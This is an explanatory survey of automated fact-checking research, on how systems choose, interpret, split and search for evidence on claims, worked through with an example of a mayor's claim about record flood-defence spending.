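Most checkable claims are never checked. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* reports that American state and local fact-checkers covered just over 1,300 claims between January and election day in 2022, and that thousands more went unchecked.

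Different organisations also choose different claims. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) covers everything that PolitiFact and Snopes, a site best known for investigating internet rumours, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims, or 6.4%, had a match among PolitiFact's 10,710. Software matched the claims by comparing their wording. In a test on hand-labelled pairs, described in the *Matching claims appendix* (2023), the software found 69% of the true matches, and 75% of the matches it reported were correct. The missed matches and the false ones roughly cancel out, so the real overlap is probably close to the measured one.

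*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Post* had both checked only one in ten of the 2016 presidential candidates' statements it examined. Markowitz and colleagues found that Snopes had covered 8 of 100 Trump statements checked by PolitiFact, and FactCheck.org had covered 21. The overlap was much larger with the *Post*, which tried to log every false or misleading statement Trump made as president and reached 30,573. Even that list lacked 116 of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. The list excluded statements that the *Post* considered true or only slightly misleading, so the *Post* may have checked some of the 116.

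The organisations differ partly because they have different aims. PolitiFact asks whether a claim is verifiable, significant, likely to spread, and likely to make an ordinary person wonder if it is true. Snopes mostly follows its readers' interest, and FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim that appears to be true. So it is not surprising that 29% of Snopes's verdicts were "True" or "Mostly True", compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. We can learn little from these percentages about how often people tell the truth. For the same reason, a politician's collected ratings are a poor measure of honesty, as Uscinski and Butler warned. Amazeen replied that fact-checkers aim to inform people about particular claims, not to rank liars.

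The small overlap also limits automated systems that begin by looking for an existing fact-check, because for most claims they will find one organisation's opinion or none. Automation may greatly widen the selection, since a machine can check a claim far more cheaply than a journalist can, but somebody still chooses the claims. When people tag a chatbot under a post, they will tend to choose whatever they already find suspicious or annoying.

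When Snopes and PolitiFact did check matching claims, they gave different ratings in 228 of the 749 cases. Lee and colleagues went through these by hand:

- In 98 cases, the difference came from Snopes's finer set of labels, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam".
- In 59 cases, the two organisations focused on different aspects of the claim. Both found that members of Congress had not had a pay rise, but PolitiFact gave some credit because their office budgets had gone up.
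- In 57 cases, the claims were similar but not the same. "Five people died" and "only one person died" in the Capitol riot were one such pair.
- In 13 cases, PolitiFact refuted something that Snopes had left as unproven, in at least one case because new evidence had appeared in the meantime.
- In one case, the ratings really contradicted each other.

In that last case, Ben Carson had written in a column that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. The claim to check was that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" referred to immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it "Mostly False".

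Lim found that fact-checkers agreed much less in the middle of the rating scales than at the ends, especially where politicians had chosen ambiguous words. An early version of the study reported "completely opposite" ratings for 14 of 70 statements, but Poynter noted that this came from cutting each scale in half, which put the adjacent ratings "Half True" and "Mostly False" on opposite sides.

### Making a claim stand alone

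A system usually receives a claim as a sentence cut out of a speech or a post. Singh, Das and colleagues (2021), in *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking*, examined claims that PolitiFact had checked and identified five things that make some of them hard for software:

- The claim is ambiguous. One mentioned "Midtown", and a search for it returned pages about Manhattan, although the claim came from Florida.
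- The search engine ranks the useful evidence too low. On average, fewer than 10% of the websites that PolitiFact cited for a claim appeared in Bing's first 50 results.
- Software cannot reach or read the evidence. About 41% of a sample of 400 of PolitiFact's sources had this problem, for example because of a paywall or because the evidence was in a table or a video.
- The evidence that turns up is unreliable, such as a blog post.
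- No single source covers the whole claim, so the system has to combine several.

Agents that open pages and search repeatedly have eased most of these problems since 2021. Ambiguity matters most at this stage, because a system that misreads the claim will search for the wrong thing. Ambiguity also makes test data less reliable. PolitiFact knew where and when the speaker was talking, but if a dataset keeps only the sentence and PolitiFact's verdict, the correct answer for anyone who sees just the sentence may be "not enough evidence".

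It is hard to say how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If a system extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", it may find that Smith opposes regulating healthcare and wrongly report the claim as false. On the other hand, a sentence about how "the court" helped Bush become president by stopping the recount in Florida does not name the court, but only one court could be meant. They propose a test:

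1. Take the extracted claim and write a second version with as much context as possible.
2. Search for evidence on each version separately.
3. Judge both. If one comes out supported and the other does not, the missing context mattered.

The short and long versions of a claim can get the same verdict even when the short one is misread. "Miller has been described as an architect" could be marked as supported because of a John Miller who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller, the architect of Trump's immigration policies. The test therefore also checks whether the evidence found for the short version supports the long one.

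Some ambiguity remains even with the whole text available. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction system, Claimify, looks for unclear references, as in "They will update the policy next year", and for grammar that allows several readings. If it predicts that a group of readers would probably not agree on one interpretation, it discards the sentence, even if parts of it are clear. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) applies this rule to social media posts. Discarding a sentence does little harm in a long chatbot answer with plenty of other sentences to check, but it would reward politicians who are vague on purpose. It is better to check each plausible reading separately.

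For the mayor's claim, the speaker settles which city it is, and the date of the speech turns "last year" into 2025. Three choices remain. The figures could be in cash, meaning the sums actually paid at the time, or in 2025 prices. They could cover construction, upkeep or both. They could also be sums the council budgeted or sums it spent. Suppose that the published accounts also give the following details, in millions:

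| Reading of the claim | 2025 | Highest earlier figure since 1990 | What the published accounts show |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending, in cash | 12.0 | 9.5 (2008) | Support |
| All spending, in 2025 prices | 12.0 | 14.8 (2008) | Refutation |
| Construction only, in cash | 7.0 | 8.0 (2008) | Refutation |
| Upkeep only, in cash | 5.0 | 3.1 (2024) | Support |
| All money budgeted, in cash | 11.5 | 12.5 (2016) | Refutation |

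The word "spent" makes the budget reading unlikely, although a press office may have taken its figure from the budget. The sentence could refer to either cash or 2025 prices. 2025 prices are more useful to a resident who wants to know whether the city is doing more against floods than it used to, and cash is more useful to somebody tracking the council's bank balance. Three of the readings are refuted whatever the paper accounts for 1950 to 1989 contain, but the two supported readings need more work because those accounts could still refute them. The checker also has to decide whether a wetland counts as a flood defence, which is another case of the open texture problem.

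### Splitting a claim into parts

Once a checker settles on a reading, the mayor's claim is a single comparison, but many claims contain more than one assertion. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. It is hard to find evidence about both halves with one search, and either half could be false without the other. Splitting the sentence, usually called decomposition, is the obvious answer to Uscinski and Butler's complaint about bundling.

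Automatic splitting became popular as a way to grade long texts written by language models. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which used a language model to break generated biographies into short statements, each containing one piece of information. It then checked each statement against Wikipedia and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. A biography with 40 supported statements out of 50 would score 80%, whereas a single verdict on the whole text would be "false".

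A short statement such as "He won it twice" cannot be checked without the text around it. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, added instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and used a second prompt to rewrite each piece to make sense on its own. It then checked the pieces with Google searches. Metropolitansky and Larson note that earlier methods like these either ignored ambiguity or assumed the context would always resolve it.

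Before Claimify, from 2025, splits a sentence into claims, a language model removes whatever is unverifiable, then resolves any ambiguity or discards the sentence if it can't. The model puts words it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see which parts the source did not state. Metropolitansky and Larson report that 99% of Claimify's claims followed from their source sentences, as graded by another language model. In a sample of 80 claims, its grades differed from the researchers' on five.

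They did not score systems on how finely they split claims, because splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state. The one about California contains "California has implemented a ban", which contains "California exists". A system that splits this far produces many trivially true claims, which raise a score like FActScore's without improving the text.

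Later work tries to control the splitting more closely. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed rule works poorly when some claims contain many more facts than others, and proposes adjusting how finely each claim is split. Systems can also have a model repair its own bad splits, but *CREDENCE* shows that this may create new compound claims while fixing old ones. It also shows that rule-based repair never increases the number of compound claims, provided that the software parses the grammar correctly.

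Splitting a claim into parts can also lose part of its meaning. Nieminen and Sankari imagine a politician comparing the average salary of politicians with that of teachers. Both figures could be accurate but the comparison misleading, for example because they count different things, and a system that checks only the figures would miss this. Likewise, splitting "no homes flooded in 2025 because the city spent a record amount on defences" into a claim about homes and a claim about spending leaves out the causal link. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) addresses this by making the model list the relationships in a sentence before splitting it, and then checking that the parts still express them.

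### When splitting helps

Experiments on splitting claims conflict. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which tested systems on real claims about numbers, splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6%. Macro-F1 is a score that combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict and weights all verdicts equally. In *MiniCheck* (2024), where the judge already had a document to check each claim against, splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller specialised models. It also took two to four times as much computation, because each claim had that many parts.

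In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which also dealt with numerical claims, splitting made the results worse. Some sub-questions were about side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. The system also sampled several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered the claim's different aspects, so splitting could add little.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for much of this conflict. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 parts, and had people label each part and mark the evidence for it. They then gave the claims to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, in several ways:

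| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.56 |
| Parts with their correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Parts with their correct verdicts, and only the matching evidence for each | 0.63 |
| Parts with only the matching evidence, but no verdicts | 0.55 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, and only the matching evidence for each | 0.60 |
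| Parts with the model's own verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

The best result depended on people supplying the matching evidence and the right verdict for every part, which no working system has. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection without either, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. Stronger models may be less easily confused, but they also need the help less. On this evidence, the best use of splitting is probably to plan a separate search for each part of a claim, and then to judge the claim as a whole.

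One reason for caution is that small error rates compound across the parts of a claim. Suppose a claim has ten parts and a system judges each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it judges all ten correctly is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need to judge each part correctly about 99.5% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a misleading source can spoil several parts at once. Depending on how the errors overlap, the probability of judging all ten parts correctly could range from 0.50, if no two errors ever occurred together, to 0.95, if they always did.

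The usual rule for combining parts, which *MiniCheck* also used, is that a claim is supported only if every part is. This rule rarely lets a false compound claim through, but it rejects many true ones because they have many parts. If all ten parts of a claim are true, the system wrongly withholds support 40% of the time. If exactly one part is false, the system passes the claim only when it misses the false part and gets the other nine right, which happens about 3% of the time.

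## Searching for evidence

After a system interprets a claim, it searches for evidence. Evidence that the search misses cannot affect the verdict, however well the system judges the evidence it finds.

### Matching words and meanings

The standard way to match words is a formula called BM25. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, give it in this form:

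score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

The software scores each document by adding up one term for every word *t* in the query. In each term, *f* is the number of times the word appears in the document, and *L* is the document's length divided by the average document length. The constants k₁ and b are usually 1.5 and 0.75. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is a weight that is larger for rarer words. One common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the store and n is the number that contain the word.

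In a store of 10,000 council documents, of which 4,000 contain "city" and 50 contain "flood", the weights are about 0.92 for "city" and 5.3 for "flood". In a document of average length, one mention of "flood" adds 5.3 to the score, while ten mentions of "city" add only 2.0 in total. Each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, because the fraction that multiplies the weight can never exceed 2.5. A mention also adds less in a long document, which is more likely to contain any given word by chance. In a document twice the average length, one mention of "flood" adds about 3.6.

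The newer method, embedding search, compares meanings instead of words. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a model turns the claim and each passage into a list of 768 numbers. We can think of each list as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. The software ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between their arrow and the claim's, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This method is weaker on exact details. The pages for 2024 and 2025 in the council's accounts mean nearly the same thing, so they will probably get nearly the same score, although only one contains the figure for 2025.

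Neither word matching nor embedding search works better on every kind of claim. Usmanova and colleagues compared simple word matching with the embedding-based system that won a 2025 fact-checking competition. On expert-written claims about biomedical research, the embedding system found 73% of the relevant documents in its top five results, and word matching found 22%. Both did very poorly on AVeriTeC's claims from the web, where word matching found 13% of the annotators' evidence and the embedding system found 7%.

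### Choosing what the judge reads

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because a BM25 score of 14 and a cosine of 0.8 are on different scales. The usual solution uses only the ranks. Each passage gets 1/(60 + rank) from every list it appears in, and the software adds these up:

| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by embeddings | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
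| 2025 accounts, "flood defences" | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.032 |
| 2008 accounts, "river embankments" | 30 | 2 | 1/90 + 1/62 = 0.027 |
| News story about a "flood of tourists" in the city | 2 | not listed | 1/62 = 0.016 |

The constant 60 makes the difference between neighbouring ranks small, so appearing in both lists matters more than being near the top of one. If each list has 40 passages, a passage that is last on both scores 2/100 = 0.020, while a passage that is first on one list and missing from the other scores 1/61 ≈ 0.016.

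A second model, the reranker, then reads the claim together with each surviving passage and reorders the passages. This is usually more accurate than comparing embeddings, which the software computes for each passage before it receives the claim. It is also much slower, so Pavlíček and colleagues apply it to only 40 candidates.

Finally, the system cuts the list to what the judge is allowed to read. Its limit is eight passages and 16,000 characters in total, or roughly 2,500 words. Stronger models can read far more, but every system has some limit, because reading costs time and money. The limit matters a lot for claims about records. To check the mayor's claim against the published accounts, the judge needs figures for 36 years, and if each year's accounts are a separate document, eight passages can't contain them all. The system would have to find a summary table or build one from each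 year's accounts.

### Searching again, and stopping

A system can find some evidence only after it has found other evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with the made-up claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". To confirm it, a system needs three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The claim mentions neither Mira nor Alder, so a single search could easily miss the last passage.

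They tested four ways of following up:

- The system shows the model the passages from the first search and asks whether they are enough and, if not, what fact is missing. It then searches for that fact, with at most three rounds of searching.
- The model writes up to three questions before it searches, marks which ones the evidence answers, and searches again for the others.
- The model plans a chain of questions and puts each answer into the next one, so it has to find "Mira" before it can ask where Mira was born.
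- An agent picks its own searches and decides which passages to read, with a limit of six searches and twelve steps.

A fact-checking system that searches repeatedly needs a rule for stopping. Normally it stops when the model rates its evidence as sufficient, and fixed limits end the search if that never happens. Neither is very reliable. In one set of tests on Wikipedia claims, 99 of the agent's 193 investigations ended because it repeated an earlier action. On AVeriTeC, the agent ended all 100 investigations itself, but it still listed an open question in 31 of them. A better rule would help, but no rule can guarantee that the next search would have found nothing, just as, in Carnap's example, no number of tests on a sheet of paper rules out a surprise in the next one.

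Extra searching did not help much in these experiments. Pavlíček and colleagues tested the system first on small stores containing only the annotators' evidence, then on the full stores, which held 20.8 million passages for Wikipedia and an archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. With a single search, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on a harder version of FEVER, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. On the full stores, the first two follow-up methods changed accuracy by between −2 and +3 points. The agent was 6 points more accurate than a single search on AVeriTeC and 5 points less accurate on the harder FEVER claims, but both differences could be due to chance. It also made about eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of one.

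The model was small, with 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably write better follow-up queries. But even that model could not have found pages missing from the store. Of the 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotators cited a web page, only 39 had every cited page in the store.

### When evidence makes the verdict worse

Stronger models have trouble with poor evidence too. Usmanova and colleagues gave the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, and changed only the evidence. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, a collection of social media claims about the climate that systems check against 394,269 scientific abstracts. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

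| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from one simple search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Passages from a search that the model could repeat once | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model got 51 claims right with no evidence and only 24 with the simply retrieved evidence. That gap is too large to be luck, even with only 63 claims. It is much less certain that the annotators' evidence helped, because the model got only four more claims right with it than with no evidence on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck. Errors in the labels could account for differences this small. When Usmanova and colleagues had two models examine 40 errors from the wider study, both models marked 38% as debatable or as mistakes in the dataset.

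The search in this test was weak. It ranked documents by shared words and passed three passages to the model, most of them probably irrelevant. A model given irrelevant passages may reasonably answer "not enough evidence", but few AVeriTeC claims have that label. The result therefore does not show that search is useless.

The 81.0% with no evidence probably overstates the model's ability too. The claims come from published fact-checks, and the model may have seen some of those in training. It could also get many right by guessing from the wording, because most AVeriTeC claims are false. Both advantages would be smaller for a new claim about last week's council meeting. The experiment is best read as a warning that a strong model can do worse with bad evidence than with its own memory. It did not test a good search engine, which might well have produced a result close to the one with the annotators'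 evidence.

It is less clear why the annotators' evidence hardly helped on ClimateCheck. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the posts are so informal that even the right abstract provides limited information about them. Someone who posts "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" has not said which ice or how fast, so part of the problem may be working out what the post claims.

### Claims that no page contradicts

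A perfect search engine would still fail if nobody had written the evidence down, and this is common with false claims. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how professionals had refuted 100 such claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved things like manipulated images or scam websites. For the other 75, they identified the fact-checkers' main strategy:

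- In 20 cases, the fact-checkers found global counter-evidence, meaning evidence that makes the claim impossible whatever the claimant relied on. For example, the transcript of an interview in which somebody asked Ron DeSantis about the coronavirus refutes the claim that nobody ever had.
- In 49 cases, they relied on what Glockner and colleagues call the source guarantee. This is the assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, what the claimant relied on. In 35 of these cases, the fact-checkers showed that the claimant's reasoning was wrong, and in the other 14, that the source was not credible, such as a satirical article.
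- In 5 cases, they refuted the claim on the grounds that no trusted evidence supported it.
- In the remaining case, they relied entirely on statements from experts.

Glockner and colleagues discuss the claim "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". If this were true, reliable news outlets would probably have reported it. Since it isn't, nobody had any reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production would not kill sharks, so a search for one finds nothing, or only people repeating the claim.

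The fact-checkers instead asked why anyone would believe it. The claim rested on the assumption that the vaccines would contain squalene, an oil that manufacturers can get from sharks. Once the fact-checkers knew this, they could show that the assumption was false. But the claim doesn't mention squalene, so a page about squalene is useless as evidence until somebody knows that the claim is based on it.

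Glockner and colleagues argue that software that works only from the text of a claim faces a circular problem here. In another of their examples, a post described a protest in the Netherlands as being against COVID-19 measures, when it was really about gas extraction. To refute the post, a system has to use a report on the gas protest. But judging by their content, the post and the report describe two different protests. The system would connect them only if it already suspected that the post was false, and it needs the connection to show that the post is false. It can avoid this problem by finding global counter-evidence or by establishing the connection from something besides the text, for instance by tracing the post's photograph to the gas protest.

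The counts probably exaggerate how often global counter-evidence is missing, because they record only how the fact-checkers refuted each claim, not every way they could have. For example, someone with a complete list of a vaccine's ingredients could refute the shark claim for that vaccine without knowing the claimant's reasoning, though they would still have to think of searching for ingredients. The sample is also small and comes from two American organisations, but the argument about circularity does not depend on the exact counts.

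The source guarantee also has a drawback, because refuting someone's reason for a claim does not refute the claim. If the mayor's only source turned out to be a satirical website, the city might still have spent a record amount. This matters less for a claim so unlikely that nobody would believe it without that reason, such as the one about the sharks, than for one like the mayor's, which could easily be true for reasons the mayor doesn't know.

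### Leaked evidence

Glockner and colleagues also found that test data often hid this difficulty. Once a fact-checker publishes a refutation, a system that searches the web can find it and use it as counter-evidence. The researchers examined 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, a large collection whose creators had gathered evidence with Google. For 69.7% of these claims, they found leaked evidence, meaning evidence from fact-checking sites or from pages that repeated a fact-check. They then read the evidence for 100 of the claims where their software had found no leak. The software had missed leaks in 32 of them, and only 15 of the 100 had any refuting evidence from before the fact-check.

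To find out whether systems relied on leaked evidence, researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the evidence. It was right about 59% of the time for claims with leaked evidence and 26% for claims without it.

*Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the same effect by restricting the search. Its system turned each claim that PolitiFact had checked into ten yes-or-no questions, searched Bing for each one, summarised the pages, and predicted which of PolitiFact's six ratings the claim had received. The system could never use PolitiFact's own pages. Its accuracy was 49.0% when it could use everything else, 33.0% when it also could not use other fact-checking sites or any page newer than the claim, and 25.5% with no evidence.

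Leaked evidence is a problem only for testing. If a person wants to know whether an old rumour is true, an existing fact-check is the best result a search could return.

### Agents that trace sources

In 2022, software could not provide the source guarantee, and Glockner and colleagues suggested building systems that trace where a claim came from, which agents now do. Caulfield's overnight run in November 2026, on 82 photographs from X, includes examples of both main strategies that Glockner and colleagues list.

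One photograph appeared to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not reach shops until June 2005. This is global counter-evidence because it shows that the scene could not have happened, regardless of who made the picture or why.

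The other example was a picture of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a photograph that a newspaper published in February 2023, showing Cena on a film set in a T-shirt and a checked skirt. A truck's tail light, a white car and the pattern on a wall were in the same places in both pictures. This match is the source guarantee, and it avoids circular reasoning because the agent could see that the backgrounds were the same without assuming that the picture was fake.

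A text claim rarely carries much evidence of its origin, though it may include a link, a distinctive phrase or an oddly precise number that an agent can follow. If the claimant got the idea from a private conversation, there is no online trail. Caulfield's results are also hard to compare with those of Glockner and colleagues, who excluded claims that required examining images.

Caulfield says that the checks require human validation, and gives no count of errors. Many of the checks drew on earlier fact-checks, some of them of photographs debunked ten years before. The agent also could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark in many AI-generated images, so Caulfield added that check by hand to a couple of the results, which took about thirty seconds. He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely automated process that handles claims in batches. These examples make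 that seem plausible for photographs, but the evidence is one person's assessment of a tool he built.

### Evidence that is offline or does not exist yet

Chen and colleagues also gave people summaries of the pages that the system had found for 50 claims, and asked them questions covering what PolitiFact had needed to know. People could not answer 36.0% of the 161 questions, and 36 of the 50 claims had at least one question that nobody could answer. Part of the problem was the search, because about a third of the pages were behind paywalls, in PDFs or otherwise blocked, and some of the system's queries were badly worded. In other cases the answer appeared only in fact-checks, because a journalist had learned it by talking to people or sending emails.

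These figures are from 2023, when the system used a predecessor of ChatGPT. Current agents can read PDFs and reword failed queries, so they would probably leave fewer questions unanswered, but they are no better at finding facts that nobody has published. An agent with an email account could ask the person who knows, but it would depend on that person replying truthfully.

The same search can also return different results over time. When Chen and colleagues repeated their searches after two months, only 30% of all the pages found appeared in both sets of results. The system's accuracy changed little, but a reader who tries to repeat a check may not find the original evidence.

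For breaking news, good evidence may appear hours or days after people want an answer. From February 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was investigating, shortly before publishing its own checks and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Three of the models labelled a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and all three gave the correct answer after Full Fact's article appeared. But two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

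Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so we cannot calculate an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had published its checks, so it doesn't show how the website would have answered before. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to posts instead of the images themselves. These are fair criticisms of the test as a guide to what most users see, but they don't affect the point about timing. Several models corrected themselves by citing Full Fact, and they had nothing of the kind to cite before its articles came out.

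### False and machine-written pages

Search results also contain more and more text and images made with AI. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact suspected AI involvement in 4 of the fact-checks it published in November 2024, and in at least 27 in October 2025. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false content made with AI accounted for nearly a quarter of everything it checked by October 2026. The increase partly reflects what Full Fact chooses to check, but the underlying amount has very likely grown a lot too.

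In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector, which flagged about 16% of them. The detector can make mistakes, and AI-generated pages are not necessarily false. The larger risk for a fact-checker is that these pages often summarize other pages, so several of them may repeat the same source.

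Pages written by people aren't always right either. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) tested 1,000 everyday search questions with known answers. Before adding any machine-written pages, the researchers took ten Google results for each question and had a language model compare them with the known answer. The model judged only 51.69% of the results correct. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, because some pages may not have answered the question and some of the known answers may be out of date.

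A single false page at the top of the search results can badly mislead a model. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six leading models on small artificial internets, with one plausible false article placed first in the results. The models' accuracy collapsed, even though they could read as many truthful pages as they liked. They did hardly any extra searching and remained far too confident. Letting a model stop when it thinks it has enough evidence is therefore risky, because a convincing false article can convince it to stop too early.

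True pages can mislead as well. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed a detail in each test question so that its answer changed, then added documents that correctly answered the changed question. These documents lowered search agents' accuracy on the original questions by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3 points. The effect was stronger when the documents looked more like direct answers. For the mayor's claim, such a document might be a report on what a neighbouring city spent, or on what this city budgeted. Filtering by a site's reputation would not remove either one, so a system also needs to check that each passage is about the same thing as the claim.

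### Searching for the flood budget

A search on the mayor's claim might begin with the words "flood defences 2025" and find that year's accounts. Embedding search could then find older accounts that use "river embankments". The agent would still have to check all 35 earlier published years, because search ranks pages by how well they match the query, not by the amounts they report. The page for 2008, the highest earlier year, would not rank higher because of its larger figure. The agent would record one figure per year and then convert them all to 2025 prices with a price index.

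The agent could also look for the mayor's source. Suppose it finds a press release from the finance department that calls 2025 spending "the highest since our online records began". If the agent can show that the mayor relied on this release, for instance because the speech repeats an unusual phrase from it, that provides the source guarantee. The agent would then know that the mayor had stretched a claim about 36 years into a claim about 76. That undermines the mayor's reason for saying "any year before", but it doesn't show whether spending was higher in some year before 1990.

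A local newspaper's archive might help with those 40 years. Suppose the agent finds a report from 1974 that the council had approved 3 million for a new river wall. The agent can't tell from the report whether the council spent the money, or over how many years. The 3 million is well below 12.0 million in cash terms but could be above it in 2025 prices, depending on inflation since 1974. The archive has gaps, and newspapers are more likely to report a new wall than a year of expensive repairs, so finding no other large sum would be only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

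Search engines can't reach the paper ledgers, but the newspaper report makes them much quicker to use. Someone who visits the council's archive can open the 1974 ledger first. If it contains a figure above 12.0 million in cash, the claim is false under either interpretation and they can stop. Otherwise, they need to read the other 39 ledgers.

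## Reaching a verdict on partial or conflicting evidence

When the search stops, the judge has to choose a label based on the evidence found. For the mayor's claim about record flood spending, that evidence might be the accounts for 1990 to 2025, a newspaper report from 1974, and nothing about most of the other years before 1990. Whether this is enough for "supported" depends partly on what the label means.

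### What the four verdicts assert

"Supported" asserts that the evidence makes the claim likely enough to accept. "Refuted" asserts that the evidence makes it likely enough to be false.

A verdict of "not enough evidence" means only that the search didn't settle whether the claim is true, so it can be the right verdict on a claim that later turns out to be true. "Conflicting evidence" means that there is good evidence on both sides and that nothing found so far explains the disagreement. When two equally reliable sources disagree, the claim is about as likely to be true as it was before the search, just as it is when a search finds nothing useful. But a "conflicting" verdict is more informative, because one of the sources is probably wrong and somebody can try to find out which.

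AVeriTeC's "conflicting" label also covers cherry-picking, although the sources behind a cherry-picked claim may agree completely. If the mayor quoted cash figures because adjusting them to 2025 prices would have spoiled the record, the sources don't contradict each other. The claim is misleading because of what the mayor left out, so a system that uses the label should report whether it found a disagreement or an omission.

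Some systems use fixed rules to decide the verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built one in which language models propose and check quotations, but ordinary program code picks the label. The code returns "refuted" if an accepted quotation contradicts the claim and none supports it, and "supported" if an accepted quotation supports the claim and none contradicts it. It returns "conflicting" only if accepted quotations both support and contradict the claim and nothing in the evidence resolves the conflict. If no quotation is accepted, it gives no verdict.

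Such rules make verdicts easy to trace, but they can fail. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single models refuted the claim, but the code gave no verdict because one of its rules prevents it from comparing figures when the claim states no time period.

Systems with fewer labels have to merge some of these meanings. RealTiCheck, the system that Arya and colleagues built for very recent claims, uses only "supports" and "does not support", so the second label covers both false claims and claims that nobody has evidence about yet. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a commercial system with a scale that runs down from "Confirmed" through "Probably true" and "Leans true" to lower levels. For a two-label benchmark, they counted only "Confirmed" as supported, which put "Probably true" claims in the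 same class as false ones.

### When a search finds nothing

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A small judge model then split articles into single claims and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. For GPT-5 mini, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle the other 30.5%. Saeed and Razniewski labeled the unsettled claims separately so that a lack of evidence would never count as refutation. Counting those claims as refuted would have raised the model's apparent error rate from 1.2% to about 32%.

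Fact-checkers sometimes refute a claim because no trusted evidence supports it, as in a few of the cases Glockner and colleagues studied.

Either practice can be right, depending on how likely the search was to find evidence if there was any. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that some event happened. Let *d* be the chance that the search would have found the event if it did happen. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the event happened is:

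P(event | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

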